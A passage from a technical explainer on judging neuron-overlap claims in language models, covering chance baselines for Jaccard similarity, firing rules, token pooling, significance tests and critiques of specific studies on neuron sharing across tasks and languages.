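chance Jaccard = p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

*Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) proves that this is the exact average for independent sets of any length, if two empty sets are assigned the chance value. The paper is about which species live in the same places, but the mathematics is the same.

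Activation ratios often differ between tokens in the same text. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* reports that the first tokens of a sequence activate many more neurons than later ones, and that the number falls exponentially after the start. If 10% of neurons were active on a first token and 1% on a later one, chance overlap would be 0.009. Using the average ratio of 5.5% for both tokens would give 0.028, about three times the correct value.

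When the firing rule fixes the number of active neurons, the number that two random sets share follows a *hypergeometric distribution*, which describes drawing without replacement. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses this distribution to test the overlap between sets of ten attention heads. The same calculation for the eight-neuron example gives the average Jaccard score for random sets of the same sizes and the probability that such sets overlap at least as much as the real ones.

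| Rule | Jaccard | Average by chance | Probability of at least this overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate above 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 24% |
| Product above 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Absolute product above 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 29% |
| Absolute product above 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 21% |
| Top-2 by absolute product | 0.33 | 0.18 | 46% |

Eight neurons are too few to show that any of these overlaps is more than chance. But part of the disagreement between the rules came from set size. Jaccard scores for the gate rule and the two magnitude cutoffs range from 0.50 to 0.67, but each is 0.23 to 0.24 above its chance value. The product's sign and top-2 still score lower after subtracting chance because they select different neurons.

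A low overlap score should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. *CASS* (2026) selects the 20% of neurons that contribute most to each task in a Qwen2.5 model and describes the overlap between tasks as generally low. Two sets of this size chosen independently at random would have a Jaccard score of about 0.11. Scores near 0.11 would therefore mean that the tasks share about as many of these neurons as expected by chance, and only lower scores would suggest that they use separate ones.

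The chance baseline has to account for every step that produced the sets. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) compares sets of parameters after removing any parameters that each set shares with another set. If every original set contains a share p of the parameters, each remaining set contains a share p(1 − p), and the chance formula has to use this smaller share. With p at 50%, chance overlap falls from 0.33 to 0.14.

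### Neurons that fire at different rates

The formulas so far assume that all neurons are equally likely to be active on a given token. If neuron i instead has its own firing rate rᵢ, it is active on two unrelated tokens with probability rᵢ². For a large layer,

chance Jaccard ≈ Σrᵢ² / (2Σrᵢ − Σrᵢ²)

Suppose 10% of neurons fire on 90% of tokens and the rest fire on about 1.1%. The average activation ratio is still 10%, but chance overlap is 0.68 instead of 0.053, because most of the active neurons on any token come from the same small group. Two unrelated tokens could therefore share most of their active neurons.

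Real firing rates can be very unequal. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, studied a six-layer language model with 32,768 ReLU neurons in each layer. In the first layer, 4.1% of neurons were active on an average token, which would give a chance overlap of 0.02 if all neurons fired equally often. But only 12.2% of the layer's neurons fired at all during a 512-token text. Half of those fired on at most 13.5% of its tokens, while the most active tenth fired on at least 94.6%. These figures imply a chance overlap of about 0.3 to 0.8 for two tokens from the same text. Rates were less unequal in the last layer, where the neuron at the 90th percentile fired on only 6.9% of tokens.

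There is some evidence that firing rates are unequal in SwiGLU models too. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) found a small group of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with high average activations that varied little between tokens, though it used only four prompts. A magnitude rule would probably count many of these neurons as active on almost every token. The choice of rule affects how unequal the rates are, so two rules with the same activation ratio can have different chance overlaps.

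Combining layers with different shares of active neurons also raises the overlap expected by chance. If 19% of neurons are active in one layer and 1% in another of the same size, the average is 10%, but chance overlap across both layers is 0.10, compared with 0.053 if 10% were active in each. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the baseline separately for each layer.

### Choosing a baseline for a claim of reuse

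The right baseline depends on what "reuse" means. An engineer who wants to keep recently used neurons in fast memory can benefit from neurons that are active on every text, so the raw overlap matters. A researcher who claims that two texts share neurons because both are in French has to show that they share more neurons than a French text and an unrelated text do.

Mirzadeh and colleagues studied neuron reuse by measuring *aggregated sparsity*, the share of neurons that have not fired on any token so far. If every neuron in a layer with sparsity s fired independently on each token at the same rate, this share would be sᵗ after t tokens. At 97% sparsity, only about 1% of neurons would still be unused after 150 tokens. In OPT-6.7B, a ReLU model, Mirzadeh and colleagues found about 50% unused after 150 tokens of Wikipedia text, averaged over layers.

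They conclude that the model reuses activated neurons, which is true in the sense that later tokens often activate neurons that earlier ones did. But unequal firing rates alone could produce the same result. If half the neurons never fired and each of the others fired on 6% of tokens, regardless of whether it had fired before, 97% would be inactive on an average token and about 50% would remain unused after 150 tokens.

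Their practical test has the same ambiguity. After the model had read 128 tokens, they alternated between running it normally and restricting it to neurons it had already loaded. Perplexity rose only slightly with these neurons, but notably with randomly chosen ones. This is good evidence that recently used neurons are worth keeping in memory. To find out whether those neurons suit that particular text, they would also have to test neurons loaded for a different text.

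The number of neurons active on at least one input can grow more slowly than the number of inputs even when all neurons fire equally often. If every neuron fired independently on 10% of inputs, eight inputs would activate 57% of neurons, not 80%, because some neurons would fire more than once. *Deja Vu* (2023) reports such slow growth and takes it to suggest that a few neurons fire very often, but the growth alone doesn't show this. Observed growth should be compared with the curve for independent firing, as in Mirzadeh and colleagues' test, instead of with a straight line.

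For claims about a topic, task or language, a simple baseline is the overlap between texts that don't share it. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) takes the average Jaccard score for pairs of inputs in the same group and subtracts the average for pairs from different groups. Neurons that are active on every input raise both averages, so they can't create a difference between them by themselves.

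A firing rule that labels more neurons active on every text can make languages look less distinct. Suppose every text activates 60 neurons, and two texts share 30 of them if they are in the same language and 15 if they are not. The Jaccard scores are 0.33 for the same language and 0.14 for different languages. If another 60 neurons were active on every text, the scores would be 0.60 and 0.45. The texts would differ in the same neurons as before, but the gap between the scores would shrink from 0.19 to 0.15.

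Leaving out neurons that are always or never active reduces this effect. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) identifies these neurons first, then compares the others by the inputs on which they fire. This requires choosing which texts to use, since a neuron that never fires on English news may fire on computer code.

### Pooling tokens into texts

Comparisons between texts, tasks or languages require pooling over tokens. If a neuron counts as active when it fires on at least one token, long texts will have large active sets. A neuron that fires independently on 10% of tokens has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.88, of firing at least once in a 20-token text. If every neuron behaves this way, the Jaccard score expected by chance between two such texts is 0.78.

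| Tokens in each text | Active set, 10% rate | Chance Jaccard, 10% rate | Active set, 1% rate | Chance Jaccard, 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.05 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.26 | 5% | 0.03 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.78 | 18% | 0.10 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 1.00 | 63% | 0.46 |

A Jaccard of 0.75 between two languages could be far above chance for single tokens and slightly below it for texts of 20 tokens.

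When neurons fire at unequal rates, pooling can lower chance overlap instead of raising it. In the earlier example, where 10% of neurons fire on 90% of tokens, chance overlap is 0.68 for single tokens but only 0.32 for texts of 20 tokens. Nearly all the frequent neurons are active in both texts, but each text also activates about a fifth of the rare ones, and these mostly differ between the two texts. With much longer texts, the rare neurons are also active in both, and overlap rises towards 1.

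Wild and Anderson measured how much real active sets grow. The middle columns give the share of neurons that fired at least once in a 512-token text or in a batch of sixteen such texts.

| Layer | Active per token | Active per text | Active per batch | Share of batch's neurons used by one text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% | 92% |
| Second | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% | 90% |
| Fifth | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% | 59% |
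| Last | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% | 61% |

For a single token, a smaller share of neurons fires in the last layer than in the first, but for a text or a batch the share is much larger in the last layer. If all the last layer's neurons fired independently at the same rate, practically every one would fire at least once during a text. The measured share is 58%, so the neurons fire at unequal rates, their firing on different tokens is dependent, or both.

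In the first layer, chance overlap depends heavily on which neurons the baseline includes. An average text uses 92% of the neurons that fire anywhere in the batch, so two such texts must have a Jaccard of at least about 0.83. If the baseline includes all 32,768 neurons, the formula gives a chance overlap of 0.065, which makes the texts' overlap look at least twelve times as high as chance. If the baseline includes only neurons that fired somewhere in the batch, chance overlap is 0.85. The texts' overlap may therefore be high only because most of the layer's neurons never fire.

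Skipping neurons also saves less when a program processes several texts at once, because it can skip only the neurons that are inactive on all of them. Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025) found in *Polar Sparsity* that the set of neurons active on at least one text grows quickly with the number of texts in the later layers of OPT-66B, another ReLU model. The set stayed small in the early layers, where less than 1% of neurons are active on an average token.

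Researchers can instead average each neuron's activity over the tokens and then apply the firing rule to the averages. *Joint sparse coding and temporal dynamics support context reconfiguration* (2026), a neuroscience paper, averages the firing rates of recorded brain cells over repeated trials, selects the 100 most active cells in each context, and calculates the Jaccard similarity between these sets. Each set always has 100 cells, so adding trials doesn't make it larger.

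Averaging also changes which neurons count as active. A neuron with a product of 4 on one token and zero on nineteen others has an average of 0.2, so with a cutoff of 0.5 it would be inactive, but it would be active if it had to pass the cutoff on only one token. Averages therefore suit questions about sustained activity and can miss a neuron that responds strongly to one rare word. Averaging signed products would also let positive and negative values cancel, so a neuron with a product of 3 on half the tokens and −3 on the others would average zero.

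Averages become more stable as texts get longer, which can raise overlap even though the size of the active set is fixed. Over many texts, each neuron's average approaches its long-run value and the ranking stops changing. Liu and colleagues note that applying TEAL to the average over an unlimited number of texts would amount to removing a fixed set of neurons. Two large collections of similar texts would then have nearly identical active sets, even if the active sets of individual texts within each collection overlapped little.

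A third option is to record how often each neuron passes a test. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) counts how often each neuron's product is in the top 1% of its layer, in a vision-language model with 18,944 neurons per layer. It also records each neuron's average absolute product and uses these averages to build control groups with similar magnitudes. Such controls would also help overlap studies separate neurons that respond to a particular task from neurons that have large outputs on every task.

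### Testing an overlap statistically

Chung and colleagues propose a *centered* Jaccard, which is the observed score minus the score expected by chance. It is positive when there is more overlap than expected and negative when there is less. They show why it is needed with data on 53 bird species on 28 islands of Vanuatu, after removing three species that lived on every island. The ordinary Jaccard score for two species had a correlation of 0.43 with how common they were, so widespread species tended to get higher scores simply because they were widespread.

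Other papers divide the observed score by the chance value, which makes results hard to compare between rules. Two identical active sets would score 3 times the chance value if each contained half the neurons, but 199 times if each contained 1%. Subtracting the chance value also limits the result. If pooling raises chance overlap to 0.78, the difference can't exceed 0.22. Reporting the observed score, the chance value and the set sizes avoids both problems.

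Chung and colleagues also provide four ways to calculate a *p-value*, the probability of a deviation at least this large if the sets were independent. One is exact but took about 41 seconds for vectors of length 500. A bootstrap method, which repeatedly resamples each vector separately, took 0.09 seconds and was accurate in simulations. They recommend a faster approximation based on the normal distribution only when computing time is the main constraint, because it was unreliable for vectors of length 100.

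A real layer has many more neurons, so the approximation should work better if its assumptions hold. For 14,336 neurons with 10% active on each token, it gives an expected Jaccard of 0.053 with a standard deviation of 0.004. A Jaccard of 0.065 would be about three standard deviations above chance, even though the tokens would share only 12% of their active neurons, compared with 10% by chance. Tiny p-values are therefore easy to get in a large model and don't mean that the overlap is large.

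The test also assumes that every position in a vector is equally likely to be active, which for neurons means equal firing rates. Resampling the vector or shuffling the neurons doesn't avoid this assumption, because it moves activity from neurons that fire often to neurons that rarely fire. The test could correctly reject independence just because some neurons are active on every input. If neurons tend to fire together, the true standard deviation is also larger than the formula implies.

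Shuffling the labels of the texts or tasks avoids this. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this *permutation test* to check whether tasks from the same cognitive domain share more neurons than tasks from different domains. The test calculates the difference in average Jaccard, randomly reassigns the tasks to domains 10,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original. Each task keeps its active set, so the neurons' firing rates and the relations between neurons stay the same.

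The number of tasks limits how strong this evidence can be. Eight tasks can be divided into two groups of four in only 35 ways, so the p-value can't be below about 0.03, even with more shuffles or thousands of neurons per task. The tasks must also be interchangeable apart from their domain. If all the language tasks had long prompts and all the mathematics tasks had short ones, the test could detect the difference in length.

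Permutation tests can test different hypotheses depending on what researchers shuffle. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) assigns neurons to families according to the arithmetic rules they seem to follow, and tests whether a neuron has the same families when a problem appears as symbols, text or code. It shuffles the assignments among neurons separately for each format, so each family keeps the same number of neurons. For addition in Llama 3 8B, the average Jaccard similarity between a neuron's families in two formats was 0.83, higher than in any of the shuffled versions, but only 54% of the neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats.

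### A baseline for neurons in BERT

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) is a good example of reporting overlap alongside the value expected by chance. Blicharz and Grunwald searched BERT, an older language model, for neurons that distinguish human writing from the output of six text generators, including GPT-4 and GPT-2. Their "neurons" are the 9,216 entries in the vectors that BERT's twelve layers produce for a special token at the start of each text, rather than feedforward neurons.

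They also selected entries without a firing rule. For each generator, they trained a simple classifier with a penalty that set most of its weights to zero, and recorded which entries had nonzero weights. They repeated this fifteen times with different splits of the data and kept the entries selected at least twelve times. This left between 45 and 62 entries per generator.

The Jaccard similarity between two generators' sets ranged from 0 to 0.24, with an average of 0.073. Random sets of the same sizes would average about 0.003, so the observed average was about 24 times the level expected by chance. A typical pair shared about seven entries, compared with 0.3 expected by chance.

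The baseline wrongly treats all 9,216 entries as equally likely choices. For the four generators trained to follow instructions, 30% to 36% of the selected entries came from BERT's last layer, which contains only 8% of all entries. Accounting for this would raise the chance value for two of these generators to about 0.005, still far below their observed scores of 0.08 to 0.24. Differences between layers therefore explain very little of the overlap.

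However, some entries may help classify almost any kind of text. All six classifiers also had to recognize human writing from the same six kinds of source, so some shared entries may respond to features of those human texts. Repeating the selection for an unrelated task, such as distinguishing news from book reviews, would provide a stricter baseline.

Blicharz and Grunwald report a much higher Jaccard, between 0.67 and 0.76, for repeated selections with the same generator, compared with 0.003 to 0.005 by chance. This shows that the method is stable, but the repetitions are not independent. Each uses four fifths of the same data for training, so any two share most of their training texts.

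Two sets with little overlap can still carry similar information. When the researchers selected entries using some families of generators and tested them on a family they had left out, a classifier limited to those entries achieved 86% to 94% of the accuracy it had with all 9,216. But randomly chosen neurons can also carry a lot of information. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, random sets scored between 0.76 and 0.86 at detecting hallucinations, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A comparison with random entries in BERT would show how much of the classifier's accuracy on the left-out family depends on the selected ones.

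### Comparing magnitudes instead of sets

Jaccard can also compare activations without first labeling neurons active or inactive. If aᵢ and bᵢ are neuron i's absolute products on two tokens, *weighted Jaccard* is

Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

When every value is 0 or 1, this measure is the same as ordinary Jaccard. Ecologists use a closely related measure, the Bray–Curtis index, when they know how many individuals of each species live at a site, as *Towards a systematic framework to assess restoration success of interventions* explains for coral reefs.

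For tokens A and B, the smaller magnitudes add up to 2.98 and the larger ones to 8.20, so the weighted overlap is 2.98/8.20, or about 0.36. Neuron 1 is active on both tokens under the gate rule, but it contributes little to the weighted overlap because its product is 2.86 on token A and 0.18 on token B. A small change in a neuron's product changes the weighted score slightly, whereas ordinary Jaccard can jump when a neuron crosses a cutoff.

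Weighted Jaccard still requires choosing a site. Applied to the absolute gate values, it gives 0.70 for tokens A and B, compared with 0.36 for the products. It also needs a chance baseline. If the products on two unrelated tokens followed the same Laplace distribution, the smaller of two magnitudes would average half the mean and the larger one and a half times the mean, so chance overlap would be 0.33, barely below the 0.36 for tokens A and B. Neurons with consistently large outputs would raise the chance value further, just as neurons that fire often do for ordinary Jaccard.

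The measure also depends on overall scale. If every product on one token were ten times as large as on the other, the score would be 0.10, even though top-k would select the same neurons. Dividing each token's magnitudes by their sum would remove this dependence. A few very large products can also dominate the score. Here, neuron 2 supplies 59% of the summed minima.

Weighted Jaccard also doesn't define a set of active neurons, so it can't be used to calculate sparsity or decide which neurons a program may skip. Researchers still need a cutoff to claim that particular neurons are shared, but they can use the weighted score to check whether a conclusion depends on that cutoff.

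Using absolute values also discards the sign. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that large products are about equally often positive and negative. Suppose neuron 2's product on token B were +3.52 instead of −3.52. The neuron would have opposite effects on the two tokens, but the weighted score would still be 0.36. The score would fall to 0.11 if products with opposite signs counted as no overlap and both their magnitudes were added to the denominator.

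## What happens to claims of reuse

Researchers have claimed that language models reuse neurons across related tasks, across languages and from one token to the next. In each case, the measured overlap depends on the firing rule and on how the researchers pooled tokens, and some findings would be quite different under another reasonable rule.

### Across tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* compares 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Different networks in the human brain support these domains. The researchers studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and concluded that language models have a similar division, with tasks from the same domain sharing neurons and tasks from different domains using largely distinct ones.

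Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The researchers score a neuron on each pair by attribution:

score = (product on the original − product on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the neuron's product affects the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative. The researchers take all values at the last token of the prompt and sum each neuron's scores over a task's pairs. They count a neuron as active for the task if its total is positive and in the top 0.1% across the whole model, which gives 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

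Because of the subtraction, a neuron that responds equally to both problems scores zero, however large its output. Suppose tokens A and B of the eight-neuron example were the last tokens of an original problem and its alternative. Neuron 5 has products of −0.81 and −0.76, so a magnitude cutoff of 0.5 counts it as active on both. The difference is only −0.05, so its score is close to zero unless the gradient is very large. The rule therefore tends to leave out neurons that respond the same way to every problem, which are the neurons most likely to be shared between domains.

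The researchers repeated the comparison at four cutoffs. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between tasks and the value expected by chance if all neurons were equally likely to be selected.

| Neurons selected | Same domain | Different domains | Ratio | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
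| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

Tasks from the same domain share more neurons than tasks from different domains at every cutoff, with a p-value below 0.0001 each time, but the size of the difference depends on the cutoff. At the strictest cutoff, the overlap within a domain is more than five times the overlap between domains, while at the loosest it is only about 40% higher. The gap also shrinks from 10.4 to 3.9 percentage points.

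The claim that the domains are largely distinct is also harder to defend at the loosest cutoff. When the top 0.1% of neurons are selected, two tasks from the same domain share about 23% of their selected neurons, and two tasks from different domains share about 6%. When the top 5% are selected, the shares are about 25% and 19%.

The researchers suggest that the strongest neurons are the most specialized, and that larger sets would overlap more anyway. If every neuron is equally likely to be selected, the second explanation accounts for little of the change, because subtracting chance overlap from both scores at the 5% cutoff raises their ratio only from 1.4 to 1.5. But the selected neurons are concentrated in the middle and late layers. If they all came from a quarter of the layers, the 5% cutoff would select 20% of the neurons there, and chance overlap would be 11%, enough to explain all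 the overlap between domains at that cutoff. At the 0.1% cutoff, chance overlap would be only 0.2%, far below the observed 3.0%. Calculating chance overlap layer by layer would show how much of the overlap between domains exceeds chance at each cutoff.

The averages also depend on how the tasks are weighted. Formal reasoning has 20 tasks, nine of them versions of arithmetic, and accounts for 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks from the same domain. It also has the highest overlap, at 14.2%, compared with 8.6% for social reasoning. Weighting the four domains equally would lower the same-domain average from 12.9% to 11.4%.

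As a control, the researchers ran the same procedure on GPT-2 small, which handles most of the language tasks but almost none of the others. Its ratio was 2.67, or 1.57 without the language tasks. They infer that the division appears only in models that can solve the problems. However, GPT-2 small has only about 37,000 feedforward neurons, so the top 0.1% is 37 neurons, and two such sets that share one neuron have a Jaccard similarity of 1.4%. Its ratio is also lower than the large models' at the same cutoff, but higher than the 2.1 they get at the 1% cutoff.

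Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, so they could share neurons because of the wording rather than the reasoning. The researchers checked this with four measures of similarity between prompts. After they accounted for similarity in sentence meaning, neuron overlap was still 0.14 standard deviations higher within a domain than between domains. With the three simpler measures, which compare words or tokens, it was 0.38 to 0.47 higher. Only some of the sharing seems to reflect what the prompts are about.

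Removing neurons leads to a different conclusion about the effect of loosening the cutoff. In Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers selected neurons for one task, replaced their values while the model did another, and measured the loss of accuracy.

| Neurons replaced | Loss, same domain | Loss, different domain | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| Top 0.1% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points | 9.0 | 16.3 |
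| Top 1% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| Top 5% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points | 2.6 | 26.4 |

As more neurons are included, the ratio falls by a factor of five while the gap nearly doubles. Specialization therefore appears to fade when measured by the ratio and to grow when measured by the gap.

The loss also depends on the value that replaces each neuron's own. The researchers used the neuron's value on the alternative problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When they set the top 0.1% of neurons to zero instead, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 6.2, and the loss within language fell from 19.6 to 8.5. In every domain, the loss was still larger on tasks in the same domain than on other tasks. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in the main experiment was not statistically significant when averaged over all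 six models.

### Average magnitude in place of attribution

A magnitude rule includes neurons that are strongly active on everything, so it should find more sharing between domains. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, used a magnitude rule to study why a model gets worse at mathematics after training on other subjects. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing in turn. Mathematics accuracy fell from 66.5% to 59.9% after the question-answering stage and to 57.7% after creative writing.

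Each neuron's absolute activation was averaged over the tokens of each text and then over all texts in a domain. The top 10% of neurons in each layer were selected for each domain, and the Jaccard similarity between two domains' selections was averaged over layers. The similarity was 0.515 between mathematics and question answering, and between 0.263 and 0.296 for creative writing and each of the other three domains. Random selection would give 0.053.

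Mathematics and question answering share about 68% of their most active neurons, while creative writing shares 42% to 46% with each of the others. Much of this overlap could come from neurons with large average outputs on any text, so the overlap with creative writing is a more useful baseline than chance. Mathematics and question answering still share clearly more than unrelated domains do, but the overlap score of 0.515, taken alone, overstates how much of the sharing is specific to reasoning. The questions also come from graduate subjects, some of which presumably require calculation, and this could raise the overlap with mathematics.

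One study finds that domains use largely distinct neurons, and the other finds that reasoning domains share many of them. Both can be right, because attribution selects neurons that help the model choose between two answers, while average magnitude selects neurons whose activations are large on average across the text. The studies also used different models, tasks and cutoffs, so comparing their figures doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the selection rule.

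Ding and colleagues also compared the neurons whose weights changed most during training. They trained a separate copy of the model on each domain and selected the 10% of neurons in each layer that had changed most. Every pair of domains had a Jaccard score below 0.19, which they describe as weak overlap. It is weaker than the overlap between active neurons, but a score just under 0.19 would still be more than three times the score expected by chance.

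Among the neurons that two domains both changed heavily, 97.4% were also in both domains' active sets. A randomly chosen neuron would be in both sets about 4% to 7% of the time. Training may partly explain this overlap. The gradient for a neuron's write vector is proportional to the neuron's product, so neurons with large products tend to receive larger updates, although the training algorithm may rescale them. If so, large changes and high activity are not independent evidence that two domains share a neuron.

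Question answering shares more active neurons with mathematics than creative writing does, and training on it reduced mathematics accuracy more. But this compares only two training stages, run in a single order. In a more direct test, Ding and colleagues undid part of the question-answering training, selecting which changes to undo by shared activity, the size of the change and whether training on the two domains had produced changes in opposite directions. With a budget of 9.8%, this recovered 57% of the mathematics accuracy lost at that stage. The result suggests that the damage is partly localized, but it doesn't show how much shared activity contributed apart from the other two criteria.

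### Neurons active in ten languages

In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) compare translations of the same text into ten languages. They count a neuron as active if its value after the activation function is greater than zero on the last token of the prompt. In their main model, BLOOMZ-7B, which has plain GELU layers, that value is the neuron's only activation, while in Llama 2 it is the gate value. They sort neurons into four classes for each text. The table gives the average size of each class on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and on a question-answering task that supplies an altered fact in another language.

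| Class | Active in | BLOOMZ, XNLI | BLOOMZ, altered facts | Llama 2, XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-shared | Every language | 9.9% | 8.7% | 22.4% |
| Partial-shared | Several, but not all | 10.3% | 13.2% | 17.5% |
| Specific | One language | 3.1% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Non-activated | No language | 76.7% | 73.2% | 55.4% |

A neuron's class depends heavily on the rule for calling it active. If tokens A and B of the eight-neuron example came from the same sentence in two languages, the gate rule would make neurons 1, 2 and 3 all-shared and neurons 5, 6 and 8 non-activated. A cutoff of 0.5 on the absolute product would instead make neurons 2 and 5 all-shared, so neuron 5 would go from active in neither language to active in both.

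Base rates limit the all-shared class much more than they limit overlap between two sets. If neurons fired independently in each language with probability r, a fraction r¹⁰ of them would be active in all ten languages. This fraction is 0.1% for neurons active half the time and about one in a million for neurons active a quarter of the time. The observed 9.9% is far too high for independent firing at equal rates.

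However, unequal firing rates could produce almost the same table. Suppose 10% of neurons always fire, 75% never do, and the remaining 15% fire independently in each language with probability 0.2. The four classes would then contain 10.0%, 9.4%, 4.0% and 76.6% of neurons, very close to the first column of results. This calculation uses no information about language or meaning. To show that translations share neurons because they mean the same thing, researchers would have to compare the translations with ten unrelated sentences in the same ten languages.

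Wang and colleagues found that almost no neuron keeps the same class across all examples of a task. On one task, which asks for the capitals of countries, fewer than 10% of non-activated neurons stay inactive throughout the test set. They conclude that a neuron's class depends on the meaning of the input. But requiring the same class every time makes even very stable neurons look changeable. The capitals task has 348 items, each in ten translations. A neuron that fires on one in a thousand inputs has a 99% chance of being inactive in all ten translations of one item, but only a 3% chance of being inactive in all translations of all 348 items.

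The definitions alone also account for the growth that Wang and colleagues report in the partial-shared class as they go from three languages to nine, which they interpret as more languages encouraging more sharing. In any model, adding a language can only enlarge this class or leave it the same size. An all-shared or specific neuron can become partial-shared, but a partial-shared neuron stays partial-shared because it is already active in at least two languages and inactive in at least one.

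The task may affect how neurons are classified because prompts for different tasks end in different tokens. The prompts for XNLI end with a question mark and those for the altered facts with "Answer:", while the prompts about capitals end with a word such as "is". Wang and colleagues found many more all-shared neurons on the first two tasks, and more partial-shared and specific neurons on the task about capitals. If the translated prompts kept the same punctuation, the last token would have been nearly the same in every language on the first two tasks. Averaging over all tokens would reduce this effect.

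They also found little relation between shared neurons and language families. In the upper layers of BLOOMZ, German shares about as many partial-shared neurons with Chinese as with French. This comparison leaves out the all-shared neurons and doesn't correct for the number of neurons active in each language. If Chinese prompts activated more neurons than French ones, Chinese would share more neurons with German by chance. The result casts doubt on the claim that related languages always share more neurons, but it isn't strong evidence that relatedness has no effect.

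### Removing shared and non-activated neurons

Wang and colleagues report that the all-shared neurons are the most important. Setting them to zero in BLOOMZ lowered XNLI accuracy from 53.8% to 16.7% in English and from 41.8% to 3.5% in German. Removing the partial-shared neurons, a slightly larger group, lowered accuracy only to 52.9% and 40.4%. Removing a random 15% of neurons had almost no effect.

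These neurons clearly matter to the model, but the test doesn't show that they matter because they are shared. XNLI has three answers, so guessing would score about 33%. An accuracy of 3.5% suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving valid answers, which is more general damage than losing an ability that languages share. Individual all-shared neurons also have much larger effects. In English, a neuron's estimated direct effect on the correct answer in the altered-facts task ranged from −0.94 to 1.85 among all-shared neurons and from −0.16 to 0.22 among partial-shared ones. A fairer control would remove neurons that have equally large outputs but are not active in every language.

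The results for the non-activated class are stronger evidence against the firing rule. In Llama 2, 55.4% of neurons had a negative gate in all ten languages. If these neurons were inactive in any useful sense, removing them should do much less harm than removing a random group of the same size. The table compares the effects of the two removals on XNLI.

| Neurons set to zero in Llama 2 | English | Average of eight other languages |
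|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 46.6% |
| Non-activated (55.4%) | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Random (55%) | 28.7% | 26.8% |

Removing the non-activated neurons did more harm than random removal in all eight languages other than English. This is surprising, because a random 55% of neurons would include about half of the all-shared ones. Random removal keeps the balance between positive and negative gates, while removing only neurons with negative gates may shift the layer's output in a consistent direction. The result agrees with Kong and colleagues' finding that models depend on negative gate values. It also means that we can't assume the model doesn't use non-activated neurons for a given language.

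In BLOOMZ, removing the non-activated neurons hurt performance about as much as removing random neurons. On XNLI, most scores in both groups were near or below chance, so the comparison is weak evidence of which group matters more. Wang and colleagues also measured each neuron's share of the layer's summed output norms. Each non-activated neuron contributed little, but there were so many that together they supplied a significant part of the total on XNLI.

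Wang and colleagues repeated the classification in BLOOMZ with cutoffs from 0 to 0.5. Raising the cutoff can only shrink the all-shared class and enlarge the non-activated one. It also can't make neurons with negative values count as active, which would require a rule based on absolute magnitude.

### Shared neurons defined by importance

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, use a rule that ignores sign. A neuron is active on a text if removing it would change the model's output by at least a threshold σ. Testing every neuron separately would take too long, so they calculate the change in the output of the neuron's own layer. For a feedforward neuron, this equals

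√(product₁² + product₂² + … + productₜ²) × length of the write vector

where t is the number of tokens in the text. Although Chen and colleagues describe the rule in terms of importance, for feedforward neurons it is a cutoff on output norm, pooled over tokens. They apply a similar calculation to rows and columns of the attention weights, which they also call neurons.

A neuron belongs to a language if it passes the threshold on each of 1,000 sentences in that language. It is *shared* if it belongs to all six languages in the study: English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. Under the study's formula, any other neuron that belongs to a language is *exclusive* to it. A neuron that belongs to five of the six languages therefore counts as exclusive to each of the five, although Wang and colleagues would call it partial-shared.

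Shared and exclusive neurons each make up very roughly 0.3% of the model, while the all-shared class makes up 9.9% in BLOOMZ and 22.4% in Llama 2. The stricter pooling probably explains much of this difference, since Wang and colleagues require a neuron to be active on only one token per language.

Chen and colleagues calculate a *shared neuron ratio* by dividing the number of shared neurons by the average number of exclusive neurons per language. In 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, they found that the ratio tends to rise from one generation to the next. Within groups of similarly sized models from the same family, the ratio's correlation with performance on multilingual tests averaged 0.92.

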